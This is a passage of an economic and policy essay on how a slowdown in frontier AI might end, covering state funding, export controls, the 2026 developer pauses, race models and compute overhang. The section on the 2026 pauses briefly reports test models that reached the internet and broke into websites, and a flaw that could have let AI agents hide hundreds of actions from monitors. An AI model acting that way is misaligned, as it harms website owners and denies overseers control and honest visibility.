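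It is hard to tell whether the spending made American industry more innovative, because NASA chose companies that were already promising and might have grown without it. Kantor and Whalley got around this by using declassified CIA reports on Soviet space technology to identify which technologies a space programme needed, regardless of NASA's preferences. They then searched American patents from before 1958 to find the industries in each county that already specialised in those technologies. Using data from 1947 to 1992, they compared the growth of these industries with that of others before and after the space race began.

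In *Moonshot*, the published version, Kantor and Whalley (2025) conclude that the programme had only modest economic effects. In an interview for the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025), they estimate that employment, output and capital at the funded companies grew by an extra 35–50% or so. Neighbouring counties and other local industries gained little, and the funded companies didn't become much more productive, even by the early 1990s. Each dollar of spending raised local output by about 30 cents. Florida State University (2026) compares this with the 60–80 cents that economists usually find for general government spending.

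The lack of benefits for other industries matters little here, because a government racing for better AI would be paying for AI itself, and NASA did achieve its own goal of reaching the Moon. The flat productivity is more worrying. NASA's contractors produced more mainly by using more workers and equipment, and an AI programme that grew the same way would speed up progress only while the money kept coming. The true result could be better than the data suggest, because they cover only manufacturing and, according to the working paper, leave out NASA's spending at universities and its own research centres.

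### Wartime research

The Second World War had a more lasting effect. The American government made one of the largest investments in applied research in its history through the Office of Scientific Research and Development. In *America, Jump-Started*, Gross and Sampat (2023) used data on every invention the office funded. They found that the spending set off clusters of technology companies across the country, and that the extra high-tech start-ups and jobs persisted until at least the 1970s. They attribute this to self-reinforcing growth, as inventors and companies benefited from being near one another.

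In the interview, Kantor attributes the space race's weak results to the applied nature of its research, which mostly combined existing ideas and sped up their development. That can't be the whole explanation, because the wartime research was applied too. The wartime research may have had stronger results partly because it was broader. The wartime office ran dozens of programmes, from atomic fission to medical treatments, while NASA's contractors worked towards one goal. If breadth made the difference, a government that wanted to speed up AI for the long term would do better to fund many lines of research than to build one enormous data centre.

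Even so, the comparison is loose, and Gross and Sampat caution in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* against generalising from the war to other settings. Few peacetime governments could direct scientists and factories as the United States did in the 1940s, and an AI slowdown alone would hardly persuade voters to accept such control.

### The reaction to DeepSeek

The nearest recent equivalent of Sputnik came in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 at a much lower reported cost, even though American rules restricted the chips that Chinese companies could buy. The release caused alarm within days, and President Trump described it as a wake-up call for American industry.

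It is much harder to find evidence that alarm led to more funding. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17% because investors worried that AI might need fewer chips than they had thought. A rival's success can therefore threaten private funding before it brings any public funding. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a $500 billion plan for data centres, on 21 January, but this was before the panic, and they planned to pay for it with private money.

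Washington's response relied more on setting priorities and granting permits faster. In July 2025 the White House published an AI strategy titled *Winning the Race*, and Trump signed an order to speed up federal permits for data centres. Faster permits could ease a power shortage, but not a shortage of memory chips.

The reaction did not visibly change the steady rise of Epoch AI's index. This is only weak evidence against rivalry as a trigger, because there was no slowdown to end and private spending was already growing fast. But it does show that a major scare about a rival can pass without a measurable change in progress.

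### State programmes and defence money

Governments have launched AI programmes since then, but the sums are small beside private budgets. In January 2025 China set up a national AI investment fund of 60 billion yuan, about $8 billion. Anthropic alone spent more than that on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. In mid-2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Its budget request for 2026 included $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, mostly drones and other uncrewed vehicles. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which orders the Department of Energy to connect its laboratories' supercomputers and data into an AI platform for science.

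Private investors also put money into defence because they expect governments to become customers. Bego (2026) reports in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, a paper for the think tank Chatham House, that defence start-ups in the United States and Europe raised $7.7 billion in venture capital between January and October 2025, more than double the total for 2024. Total private defence investment in 2025 exceeded $48 billion. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 was a major cause, so the record investment came about three years after the shock.

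Much of this money pays for using AI in drones and other military systems, which may do little to improve the most capable models. Bego expects smaller countries to be among the main beneficiaries, since defence orders could help their AI companies grow. More countries would then be able to build decent systems.

### Could a government replace private investors?

Bego describes two ways governments might react if investors lost faith in AI. They could come under pressure to support the industry for strategic reasons, which would let high spending last longer. Or competition could shift towards cheap, openly available models and their practical use, where China and smaller countries are better placed. In the second case, rivalry would continue at full strength without restoring growth at the frontier. The outcome would depend largely on whether governments still believed that the most capable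 model gave its owner a decisive advantage.

Suppose they did believe it, and the United States spent the same share of national output on AI as it once spent on space. NASA received over 0.7% in the mid-1960s, which in today's American economy of about $30 trillion would be around $210 billion a year. Bego estimates that the largest American technology companies invested over $300 billion in infrastructure in 2025, and the figure has risen since. A programme on the scale of the space race could therefore replace a large part of the private investment, but probably not all of it.

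A government would find it harder to restore the growth in AI spending than to replace part of the spending that was lost. NASA's budget could rise sevenfold in five years because it started at less than 1% of federal spending. A government that took over AI spending near its peak would start at about the level where NASA's budget stopped rising. On Nesov's projection, the largest training system of 2028 would cost two-thirds of the programme's annual budget, and the largest of 2030 would cost nearly four years of it.

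If private spending stayed flat and the government matched it dollar for dollar, the compute for the largest training runs would double. During the boom, that much growth took a little over six months. If capability keeps following compute as Whitfill and colleagues assume, a rough calculation suggests the frontier would gain about 8 extra points on Epoch AI's index. Over a four-year programme, that is 2 points a year, far less than the 10 points a year needed to restore the old rate in the earlier worked example. The government would have to keep doubling its budget to get more.

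Public support has a better chance of limiting a fall. If investors panicked and private spending halved, a government could replace the lost money and keep a slowdown from getting worse. It could lend money, guarantee purchases or sign contracts with existing AI companies, which would be faster than building its own facilities. Government facilities can be slow to build. When Cooper ran a NASA centre in the 1970s, he took a week to approve an experimental parallel computer in January 1977, but the machine did not arrive until May 1983.

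It therefore seems plausible that rivalry could bring a few years of emergency funding, but much less plausible that it could restore the old pace for long by itself. A government could contribute more by funding new methods as well as larger training runs, though it couldn't know in advance which methods would work. Its willingness to pay would also depend on whether the rival still looked dangerous. If a shortage of chips or ideas had slowed both countries, neither might achieve anything that alarmed the other. However, a follower can catch up more easily when the frontier is moving slowly, and that could still alarm the leader.

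### Export controls and a war over Taiwan

Rivalry can also cause a slowdown, because states restrict their rivals' access to chips. The American export controls that began in 2022 limit China's purchases of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. These controls slow the frontier directly only if Chinese companies would otherwise be leading it. They also slow it indirectly, because chip makers lose sales that would have paid for research. But they give China more reason to build factories, which could one day speed up development by adding to the world's chip supply.

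The controls also make it harder for China to take over if American investors pull back. A commenter on *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline*, a scenario posted online by April 2025, expected Chinese companies in 2027 to have between a hundredth and a tenth of the American training compute if AI did not become a priority. The commenter thought brilliant engineering could sometimes overcome such a gap, but not reliably.

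The scenario was written as an alternative to *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years. Its author doesn't claim that the scenario is the most likely future. In it, a trade war and a depression have already weakened AI companies when China invades Taiwan in late 2026. Engineers at TSMC, the world's largest contract chip maker, destroy their factory to keep China from capturing it. The United States and China both rush to build replacements, but even optimistic projections put completion more than four years away.

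Meanwhile the American president limits the share of chips that the leading AI company may use for itself, and China pools its remaining chips to try to overtake. A Chinese developer trains a model slightly better than its best human researcher, partly with stolen American methods. The model's release shocks Americans and leads to heated sessions in Congress, much as Sputnik did. But the alarm can't increase compute, because there are no more chips to buy. By the end of 2027, progress has become very slow.

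Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, objected that the scenario ends too soon. It explains why superhuman AI doesn't arrive in 2027 but leaves out 2028 and 2029, so it never reaches the recovery. The new factories would open around 2031. If both countries finished the giant factories they had planned, the world could then have more capacity than before the war. Researchers would also have improved their methods in the meantime. In the story, they believe a roughly 100-fold gain in efficiency may still be possible, which would equal about three and a half years of compute growth at the old rate.

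A fast recovery is therefore conceivable, with rival states funding the factories, but it would start from far behind. At the rates in the earlier worked example, four years of rebuilding would leave the frontier 40 points below where it would have been without the slowdown. Even if progress then returned fully to the old rate, the frontier would remain about 32 months behind.

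## Would competition end a slowdown that developers chose?

A company that has slowed down by choice can speed up again immediately with the chips and staff it already has, without waiting years for new chip factories. Competition gives it a reason to do so, because rivals gain ground while it waits. OpenAI and Anthropic both held back training in 2026. OpenAI's pauses lasted only weeks, and it has since resumed most of the work, so there is still no example of how a long slowdown would end.

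### The pauses of 2026

Since July, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all reported that models under test did things their developers had not planned or had forbidden. Some of the models reached the internet and broke into websites, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*. OpenAI reacted first by stopping research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or reach the internet, then let the runs restart one by one as it cleared them. It also paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning of the latest models it meant to release, which is the part of post-training that rewards a model for successful attempts.

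OpenAI announced the two-week halt on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It already had another reason for caution. On 7 August it had said it would slow work on Astra, its next flagship model, because Astra might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks without human help. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading developer had previously committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks.

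Smaller training runs continued under tighter rules, but OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. It restarted that run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Four days later it declared Astra's safeguards good enough for release, though it was still holding back some smaller experiments.

A second halt began on 20 September, after a research model got limited access to the internet. It covered reinforcement learning and internal use of OpenAI's frontier models, and ended on 1 October, after 11 days (Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). OpenAI also scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, but the next version, GPT-6.2, was among the models in Hong's office tests.

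Anthropic's pre-training delay, which Amodei announced on 30 November, is different because, by the company's account, no incident forced it. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company would wait longer if necessary. Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and plans to move over 100 more, including some who led capabilities work. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei presents all these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

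| Developer | What it held back | How long | Position at the end of November |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models for release | Two weeks, in the summer | Resumed by 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Resumed |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 20 September to 1 October | Resumed |
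| Anthropic | Pre-training of its next model | November to at least January | Still on hold |

The halts brought expenses beyond the lost days. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its new monitoring uses extra compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference being monitored, and this continues after training resumes. Experts who spoke to Fortune for *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) estimated the investigation's compute bill at $4–15 million, which is small by comparison.

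### What outsiders can check

Nearly everything in the table comes from the companies themselves. OpenAI disclosed on 23 October that it had resumed training on 1 October, so for three weeks the public did not know the second halt was over. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review. One weakness could have let AI agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

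Checking whether a pause changed anything is even harder. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished pre-training one group of models and moved on to post-training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that faking a pause would be so serious a deception that an employee would probably expose it. That offers some protection, but an outsider would need to see the original training schedule to be sure.

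In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes placing outside evaluators inside the companies, with access like an employee's, as the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. The paper compares this to some bank supervisors' work alongside bank staff. Anthropic committed to this in September and OpenAI followed, but thezvi reports that neither has given evaluators the full access it promised, partly because both have trade secrets to protect.

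OpenAI has said it resumed because its safeguards had improved, and there is no direct evidence that competition hurried it. However, OpenAI itself decided how much improvement was enough. A company under pressure from rivals could lower that standard without anyone outside noticing.

### Why a lone developer would start again

An example with two leading laboratories, A and B, shows the pressure. Each must decide whether to hold back or continue. The numbers rank the outcomes for each laboratory from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

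| | B holds back | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A: 3, B: 3 | A: 1, B: 4 |
| A continues | A: 4, B: 1 | A: 2, B: 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by doing the same and 4 by continuing. If B continues, A gets 1 by holding back and 2 by continuing. A does better by continuing in either case, and so does B. They therefore end up with 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by both holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promising to hold back doesn't help, because each laboratory gains by breaking its promise.

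The result changes if the laboratories fear the technology enough. Suppose racing ahead of a paused rival is worth only 2.5, because the developer might lose control of its own system. Each laboratory then holds back unless it expects the other to continue. A pause can last as long as each side trusts the other, which makes verification far more valuable.

Anthropic's behaviour fits the second version better. Amodei wants a slowdown that covers everyone, and says his company would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. But in February Anthropic dropped a promise to pause training if a model's capabilities exceeded the company's ability to control them. Axios reports that Anthropic based its explanation on the case of one developer pausing to add safety measures.

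A commenter on StanislavKrym's post gave illustrative numbers for this reasoning. If the chance of a good outcome is 80% when Anthropic builds powerful AI first but 60% when another developer does, stopping alone makes a good outcome less likely. The weak point is the 20-point difference, because every laboratory can believe that it is more careful than the others.

### How much delay can a leader afford?

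*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models this pressure mathematically. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI. That AI is safe with probability s. If it is unsafe, every team gets a payoff of 0. If it is safe, the winner gets 1 and the others get 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

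Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and let the leader be ahead by Δ. To win, the follower must cut its safety to just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's level. That gives it a payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. The follower has no reason to overtake as long as

(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, which means s ≤ Δ/e

The leader can take full precautions only if its lead, Δ, is at least as large as the enmity between the teams, e. Otherwise, it can take only a fraction Δ/e of full precautions.

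The same formula works in months. If the lead is Δ months, the leader can spend up to Δ/e months on precautions before the follower gains by rushing. Amodei wrote that American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Reading "a few" as three gives these limits:

| Nearest competitor | Lead | Affordable delay if e = 1 | Affordable delay if e = 0.5 |
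|---|---|---|---|
| Another American laboratory | 3 months | 3 months | 6 months |
| A Chinese laboratory | 6–12 months | 6–12 months | 12–24 months |

A six-week delay uses up half of a three-month lead, so Anthropic can accept it even against a bitter rival, but it could not accept a year's delay. The American competitor determines the longest delay Anthropic can accept, unless Anthropic minds a Chinese victory much more than an American one. The limits for the two rivals become similar when e is 0.5 for the American rival and 1 for the Chinese one.

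In the full model, more teams, more enmity, and more information about each other's capabilities usually make a disaster more likely. Better-informed teams give up more safety because a team that knows it is slightly behind also knows exactly how much caution to drop. This suggests that embedded evaluators should publish whether a company is keeping its promises, but perhaps not how far ahead it is.

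The model has one finish line and one winner. Real developers sell new products every few months, and a company that falls a little behind can recover with its next release, so a short delay does less harm than it does in the model. The model also treats precautions as always slowing a developer down. Parrack (2026) disputes this in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, since failed training runs, forced pauses and the cancelled release have already set OpenAI back by weeks to months. A company that moved more steadily might lose no time overall.

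### What rivals and governments did

Other companies mostly supported Amodei in words. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all backed Amodei's September essay. The concrete pledge was OpenAI's promise to admit evaluators, which does not by itself slow development.

Google announced a new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September, while OpenAI's second halt was still in force (9to5Google, *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown, but he also said that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). Companies evidently hold products back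 for their own reasons, even when they reject a general slowdown.

President Trump refused to slow AI development. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins", which in the race model means an enmity close to 1. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, his former AI adviser David Sacks had put the American lead at only six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". The White House agreed an accord with leading companies that supports steps similar to embedded evaluation, but the accord does not limit the pace of development.

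China's reaction was hostile too. The *Global Times*, a state-run newspaper, described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. Its suspicion had some basis, since Amodei wanted democracies to slow down together while keeping as large a lead as possible. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* points out that Trump and Amodei both want to keep China behind, though they disagree about slowing down.

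In September, the two governments nevertheless agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents and on further dialogue. Amodei (2026) welcomed the hotline in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It could stop an accident from turning into a crisis, but it does not limit training, so it does not change the incentive to race.

In early 2025 Amodei told ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, that the United States and China were in a kind of "Hobbesian international anarchy", in which no law could bind both. He proposed using export controls to build a lead and then spending part of it on safety. With a two-year lead, for example, six months, or a quarter of the lead, might go on making systems safe. He now estimates the lead at six to 12 months, a quarter of which would be six weeks to three months. Anthropic's delay is at the bottom of that range.

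### Would followers slow down too?

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that Chinese developers would slow down if American ones waited, because much of their speed comes from following, which it compares to cycling in another rider's slipstream. Followers can use distillation, copy published methods, hire people who know what worked, steal secrets, or wait a few months and buy the same training data for much less. People who fear China assume instead that its developers would keep going at full speed.

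The argument depends on how far behind China would be without this help. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much AI compute as Chinese ones, and that this alone should put them about 13 months ahead. It attributes most of the difference, about 6.5 months, to distillation.

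If American companies stopped improving their models altogether and Chinese companies kept up their present pace, the Chinese companies would catch up in about seven months. If their progress depends on American work, catching up could take 13 or 14 months, because they would have to cover the remaining distance alone once they had learned what they could from the existing models. The true figure is probably in between, because they would keep what they had already learned.

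A partial slowdown would reduce the American lead by less. A factor of sixteen is four doublings, so by the Institute for Progress's figures, each doubling of compute adds a little over three months of lead. If that relationship held, American laboratories that halved the compute they use for development would lose about that much of their lead.

These results depend heavily on the compute estimate. Parrack puts the American advantage at about nine to one between the two countries, but only about 3.5 to one between a leading American laboratory and a Chinese counterpart. By the same arithmetic, nine to one would give a lead of ten months, and 3.5 to one a lead of about six. Six months is less than the gap Epoch AI observes, so either the laboratories' compute advantage is larger than 3.5 to one or something besides compute keeps the Americans ahead. In either case, a lead of 13 months looks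 like the optimistic end of the range.

There is better evidence that the copying takes place. ChinaTalk cites reports from Anthropic that Chinese companies had about 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's models, most of them by MiniMax and focused on programming. A later campaign by Alibaba involved 151 million exchanges. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests this has cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%. But followers can still see a model's finished code and actions, and they can check the code by running it.

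Better defences against copying would widen the American lead, which would allow a longer pause. But a follower that could no longer copy the leader would also have less reason to slow down when the leader did. A pause would then depend on the size of the lead and much less on followers slowing down with the leader.

Delaying releases is different from delaying development. If American companies waited an extra six months to release each new model, Chinese developers would have to wait six months longer to learn from it, and the gap between the two countries might stay about the same or even widen. Progress inside the American companies could continue at full speed, while public scores on Epoch AI's index showed a slowdown followed by a rapid recovery.

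If the leading American developer paused alone, China might be held back for some months because it depends on the leader, but the developer's American rivals could still catch up. OpenAI and Google have their own chips, data and methods, and neither needs to copy Anthropic to improve.

### Legal limits

A law could remove domestic laboratories' incentive to defect. In the payoff table, a laboratory gains one point by continuing, whatever the other does. A penalty worth more than one point would make holding back the better choice for both. Amodei told ChinaTalk that this was the advantage of competing with other Western companies, because if someone passes a law, OpenAI, Meta, Google and xAI all have to follow it.

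In his latest essay, Amodei proposes such a law for frontier companies. Regulators could block the training, release or internal use of dangerous models. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to build the next one, except for safety work. That is four to six times as long as the 14-day wait Anthropic voluntarily accepts while its rivals are free not to wait. He would also stop developers from passing certain capability thresholds unless their safety had improved to match, but Diario TI notes that he gives no values for these thresholds.

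AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, by the group behind *AI 2027*, goes further. More than 1,000 employees of frontier companies had just signed a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to control the pace, and the group offered four ways to begin at home:

- The government could order a temporary halt to all improvement of frontier models. Companies would have to spend all their compute on serving customers.
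- It could require them to spend at least 70% of their compute on customers and 25% on safety research that they publish, which would leave 5% for improving capabilities.
- It could let them use AI in research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier.
- It could cap the risk each company creates, as outside assessors judge it, for example at a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe per month.

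An auditor can check the compute rules by counting. The rules also let companies keep earning money from existing models, which makes a slowdown easier to bear. A regulator can hardly tell safety work from capabilities work, but the publication rule for safety research works around this problem, because a company that used its safety compute for capabilities work would have to share whatever it discovered with its competitors.

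A cap on risk would match the real aim more closely. It would let a company speed up when it had shown that doing so was safe. But it relies on assessors who can credibly estimate the risk of unprecedented events while companies press them for favourable estimates. A government could also use it to punish a company it disliked.

Any of these laws would shift the competitive pressure from the laboratories to the government. The AI Futures Project suggests that the United States could relax the risk cap if China sped up. That makes sense if the aim is to avoid falling behind, but a rival's progress could still end the slowdown for every American company at once. Amodei tries to prevent this by combining the limits with tighter export controls, and thezvi lists three bills he supports for the purpose. The combination might work, but the White House opposes the slowdown and has been willing to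 sell China some advanced chips.

### Two earlier moratoria

Biologists have twice stopped promising research over safety fears. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, published in July 1974, Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists around the world to put off certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. They worried that bacteria might spread new genes for drug resistance or cancer. Nobody could compel researchers to comply, but the field was small, and some of its leaders had signed the request.

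The full halt lasted about seven months. In February 1975, about 140 scientists and other participants met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with suitable precautions. The riskiest experiments stayed on hold. In June 1976, the National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the research, replaced the Asilomar arrangements with formal guidelines, then relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen.

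Competition played little part in ending that moratorium, but it intensified soon afterwards. *Invisible Frontiers* (Hall, 1987) describes the race to make human insulin in bacteria. A Harvard team wanted to use a natural human gene, but the rules required such strict containment that the scientists took their experiment to a military laboratory in England, where it failed. The young company Genentech won by building the gene chemically, a method the guidelines did not cover, and announced its success in 1978.

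The second case began in October 2014 when, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for "gain-of-function" studies that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or easier to spread. It asked researchers with other funding to pause voluntarily. McNeil reported in *A Federal Ban on Making Lethal Viruses Is Lifted* (2017) that the decision halted 21 projects, but officials let ten of them continue over the following three years. The pause ended in December 2017, when the government introduced a special review for such proposals, which two influenza projects later passed.

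Both moratoria ended when somebody had written rules for continuing the work, not because one participant resumed work early. That is encouraging for people who want AI developers to slow down together, but the scientists of 1974 had little money at stake, and the researchers of 2014 depended on the government that imposed the pause. AI companies have private funding, paying customers and rivals a few months behind, so their situation looks more like the insulin race than the 1974 moratorium.

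A single company's pause will therefore probably last weeks or a few months, as those of 2026 have so far. A slowdown backed by law could last for years, like the gain-of-function pause, and might end gradually as regulators approved one training run after another. It could also end suddenly if a government decided that a foreign rival was catching up. A sudden end would affect the frontier much more than one company's restart, because every developer could speed up at the same time.

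## Would progress jump once a pause ended?

If developers stop their largest training runs while factories keep delivering chips and researchers keep running small experiments, unused chips and methods accumulate, creating a compute overhang. A developer could then restart with a far larger run than its last one, and capability might jump by as much as it normally rises in most of a year.

An overhang of this kind can only follow a deliberate slowdown, because developers who are short of chips or money have nothing in reserve. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* treats a cap on the size of training runs as the central case. It compares two simple accounts of what happens when the cap ends, one in which progress catches up immediately and completely, and another in which it merely resumes, so that a one-year pause delays it by a full year. AI Impacts expects the outcome to fall between the two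 but doesn't know where.

### A one-year hold

As an illustration, suppose that hardware normally multiplies the compute in the largest training run by 3.5 a year, close to the rate Nesov calculated for 2022–2026. Suppose also that better methods multiply what developers get from that compute by another 3 a year, slightly below the 3.5 that Whitfill and colleagues estimate. Usable compute, which combines both gains, then grows 10.5-fold a year.

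Now suppose a government bans large training runs for one year. Hardware still grows 3.5-fold, but methods improve at half their usual speed, which means by a factor of √3, or 1.73. When the ban ends, the first run can have 3.5 × 1.73 ≈ 6.1 times the usable compute of the last one. Without the ban it would have had 10.5 times as much. The remaining delay is the time that normal growth needs to cover the difference:

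months behind = 12 × ln(10.5 / 6.1) / ln 10.5 ≈ 2.8

If scores on Epoch AI's index rise with the logarithm of usable compute, the first model after a year-long ban on large training runs gains about 11.5 points at once. The frontier normally gains 15 points in a year, so the ban delays progress by less than three months. Progress then continues at its old rate, because that one run has used up the surplus that built up during the ban.

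The result depends heavily on whether investors keep raising their budgets during the ban. If they stop, hardware improves only through price-performance, at about 1.4-fold a year, and the delay grows to about 7.5 months. The table adds cases in which the ban covers research too.

| What happens during the year | Growth from hardware | Growth from methods | First run compared with the last | Months behind the old path |
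|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 3.5 | 3 | 10.5 times | 0 |
| Large runs stop | 3.5 | 1.73 | 6.1 times | 2.8 |
| Large runs and research stop | 3.5 | 1 | 3.5 times | 5.6 |
| Large runs stop and investors hold budgets flat | 1.4 | 1.73 | 2.4 times | 7.5 |
| Large runs and research stop, and budgets stay flat | 1.4 | 1 | 1.4 times | 10.3 |

The loss from a short pause is tiny. At the rates in the second row, six weeks without large runs would set a developer back about ten days. If a leader paused alone, its lead might shrink by much less than the length of the pause, provided it could use its new chips as soon as it resumed.

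### Could developers use the surplus at once?

Larger training runs are harder to get right. AI Impacts argues that a run of 10^28 operations would go better if the developer had completed one of 10^27 a year earlier. According to a reply to *Slowdown After 2028*, the work involved includes building the infrastructure, finding enough data and avoiding mistakes that would ruin the run.

After a one-year ban, the jump in compute seems manageable. The largest run would use 3.5 times as much raw compute as before. Nesov's figures imply larger increases, of 11- to 14-fold, between the training systems of 2022 and 2024 and between those of 2024 and 2026. After a three-year ban, the increase would be 43-fold, and developers would have had no intermediate runs to practise on. Any time they spent fixing problems would add directly to the delay. Three months of repairs after the one-year ban would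 leave them almost six months behind.

The assumption about methods is harder to judge. The same reply to Nesov gives a low-confidence guess that if compute growth and hiring stopped entirely, algorithmic progress would take two or three years to slow by half. Companies would meanwhile learn to make better use of the staff and chips they had. If the decline were steady, methods would still improve at 85–90% of their normal speed in the first year, and the delay in the example would shrink from 2.8 months to less than one month. The guess is about a harsher freeze than a ban on large runs, since compute would stop growing as well. With hardware frozen, the developers in the example would end the year about seven months behind.

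In Whitfill and colleagues' model, algorithmic progress adjusts faster, within months of a change in experimental compute. But a ban on only large training runs would let experimental compute keep growing, and might free chips for more experiments. In that case, the model would show no slowdown in algorithmic progress.

Both estimates suggest that half speed is too pessimistic for a short ban on large runs. But they may miss some of what researchers learn from frontier models. AI Impacts notes that better models can help with research and produce useful data, and that some methods work best only at large scale. Researchers could still use the models they had when the ban began, so they would probably lose more the longer the ban lasted.

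A ban on research would leave a smaller surplus, but it would be much harder to enforce. A commenter on the 2023 post *Against “argument from overhang risk”* estimates that pausing only the largest training runs would leave about 90% of the problem. The commenter also thinks this is the only kind of pause anyone can realistically hope for.

### Where the chips would go

Developers would not leave their chips idle for a year if they could earn money from them, and the AI Futures Project's proposed halt would require developers to serve customers. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues also prefer moving compute and researchers from the riskiest work to safety and wider use of existing AI.

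Serving customers has two opposite effects on the overhang. It brings in money for more chips, which makes the bad case of flat budgets less likely. But to train a huge model after the pause, a developer has to take chips away from paying customers. If it could free only half the compute it had planned to use, the delay in the main example would rise from 2.8 months to 6.3 months.

Even a rule that reserved all compute for customers would not stop every kind of preparation for the end of a pause. The AI Futures Project warns that companies might generate training data and save it for later, and that engineers would keep making models cheaper to run. It suggests barring companies from training on customer data or buying AI-generated data, with auditors inside the companies to check.

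### Would investors and chip makers carry on?

*Against "argument from overhang risk"* argues that the surplus would be small. A pause would reduce demand for nearly everything that goes into AI progress. Chip makers would invest less in research and factories, developers would build less infrastructure, and fewer people would enter the field. Many of the missing steps also have to happen in order, so developers could not complete them all as soon as the pause ended. The post cites the 2023 chip shortage as evidence, since manufacturers that were cautious during a boom would presumably be more cautious after losing orders.

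Several commenters disagree, pointing out that chip makers also sell to gamers and to companies that run existing models, and that cuts in research might take a few years to begin because of existing commitments. As of 2026, the commenters seem closer to the truth about a one-year pause, because buyers have already signed long-term contracts for memory and can't easily cancel a half-built data centre. The post's argument is much stronger for a pause of five or ten years, because investors would have time to put their money elsewhere.

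One commenter went much further, estimating that a three-year pause would let the next run be 32,000 times larger. The commenter multiplied a 64-fold gain in hardware for the same money by a 64-fold gain from methods and an eightfold rise in spending. The hardware figure is far too high, because price-performance that improves 1.4-fold a year gains only about 2.7-fold in three years. Even if budgets keep rising and methods improve as fast as before, the rates in the worked example give about 1,160-fold growth over three years.

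That 1,160-fold increase would also have happened without a pause. An overhang can return developers to the old path, but it can't put them ahead of it unless the pause itself speeds something up. The main drawback of a rebound is that people get less time with the intermediate models.

### Other technologies

There are few precedents for a rebound. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* describes a search through several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases where an outside event interrupted a clear trend and progress then quickly returned to that trend. The search found no good example.

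The closest example of such a jump was the land speed record. Nobody broke it between 1939 and 1947, and significant progress resumed only in 1963. The Second World War had diverted industry to other work, but it had also sped up the development of jet engines. Private buyers could not easily get those engines until after 1958. Once someone put one in a car, records rose extremely fast for two years, then stalled again without quite returning to the old trend.

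There was no sign of a rebound after Prohibition in the United States either. Industrial methods improved between 1920 and 1933, and other countries kept producing alcohol, so American producers might have returned with much lower costs. There are no good price data, but Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest a sudden fall in price.

The post offers several explanations for the lack of rebounds. Temporary bans tend to become permanent or end with stricter rules than before. Investors lose interest in a technology they can't sell, and skilled people choose other careers. Demand for the technology's main input also falls, as it might for AI chips.

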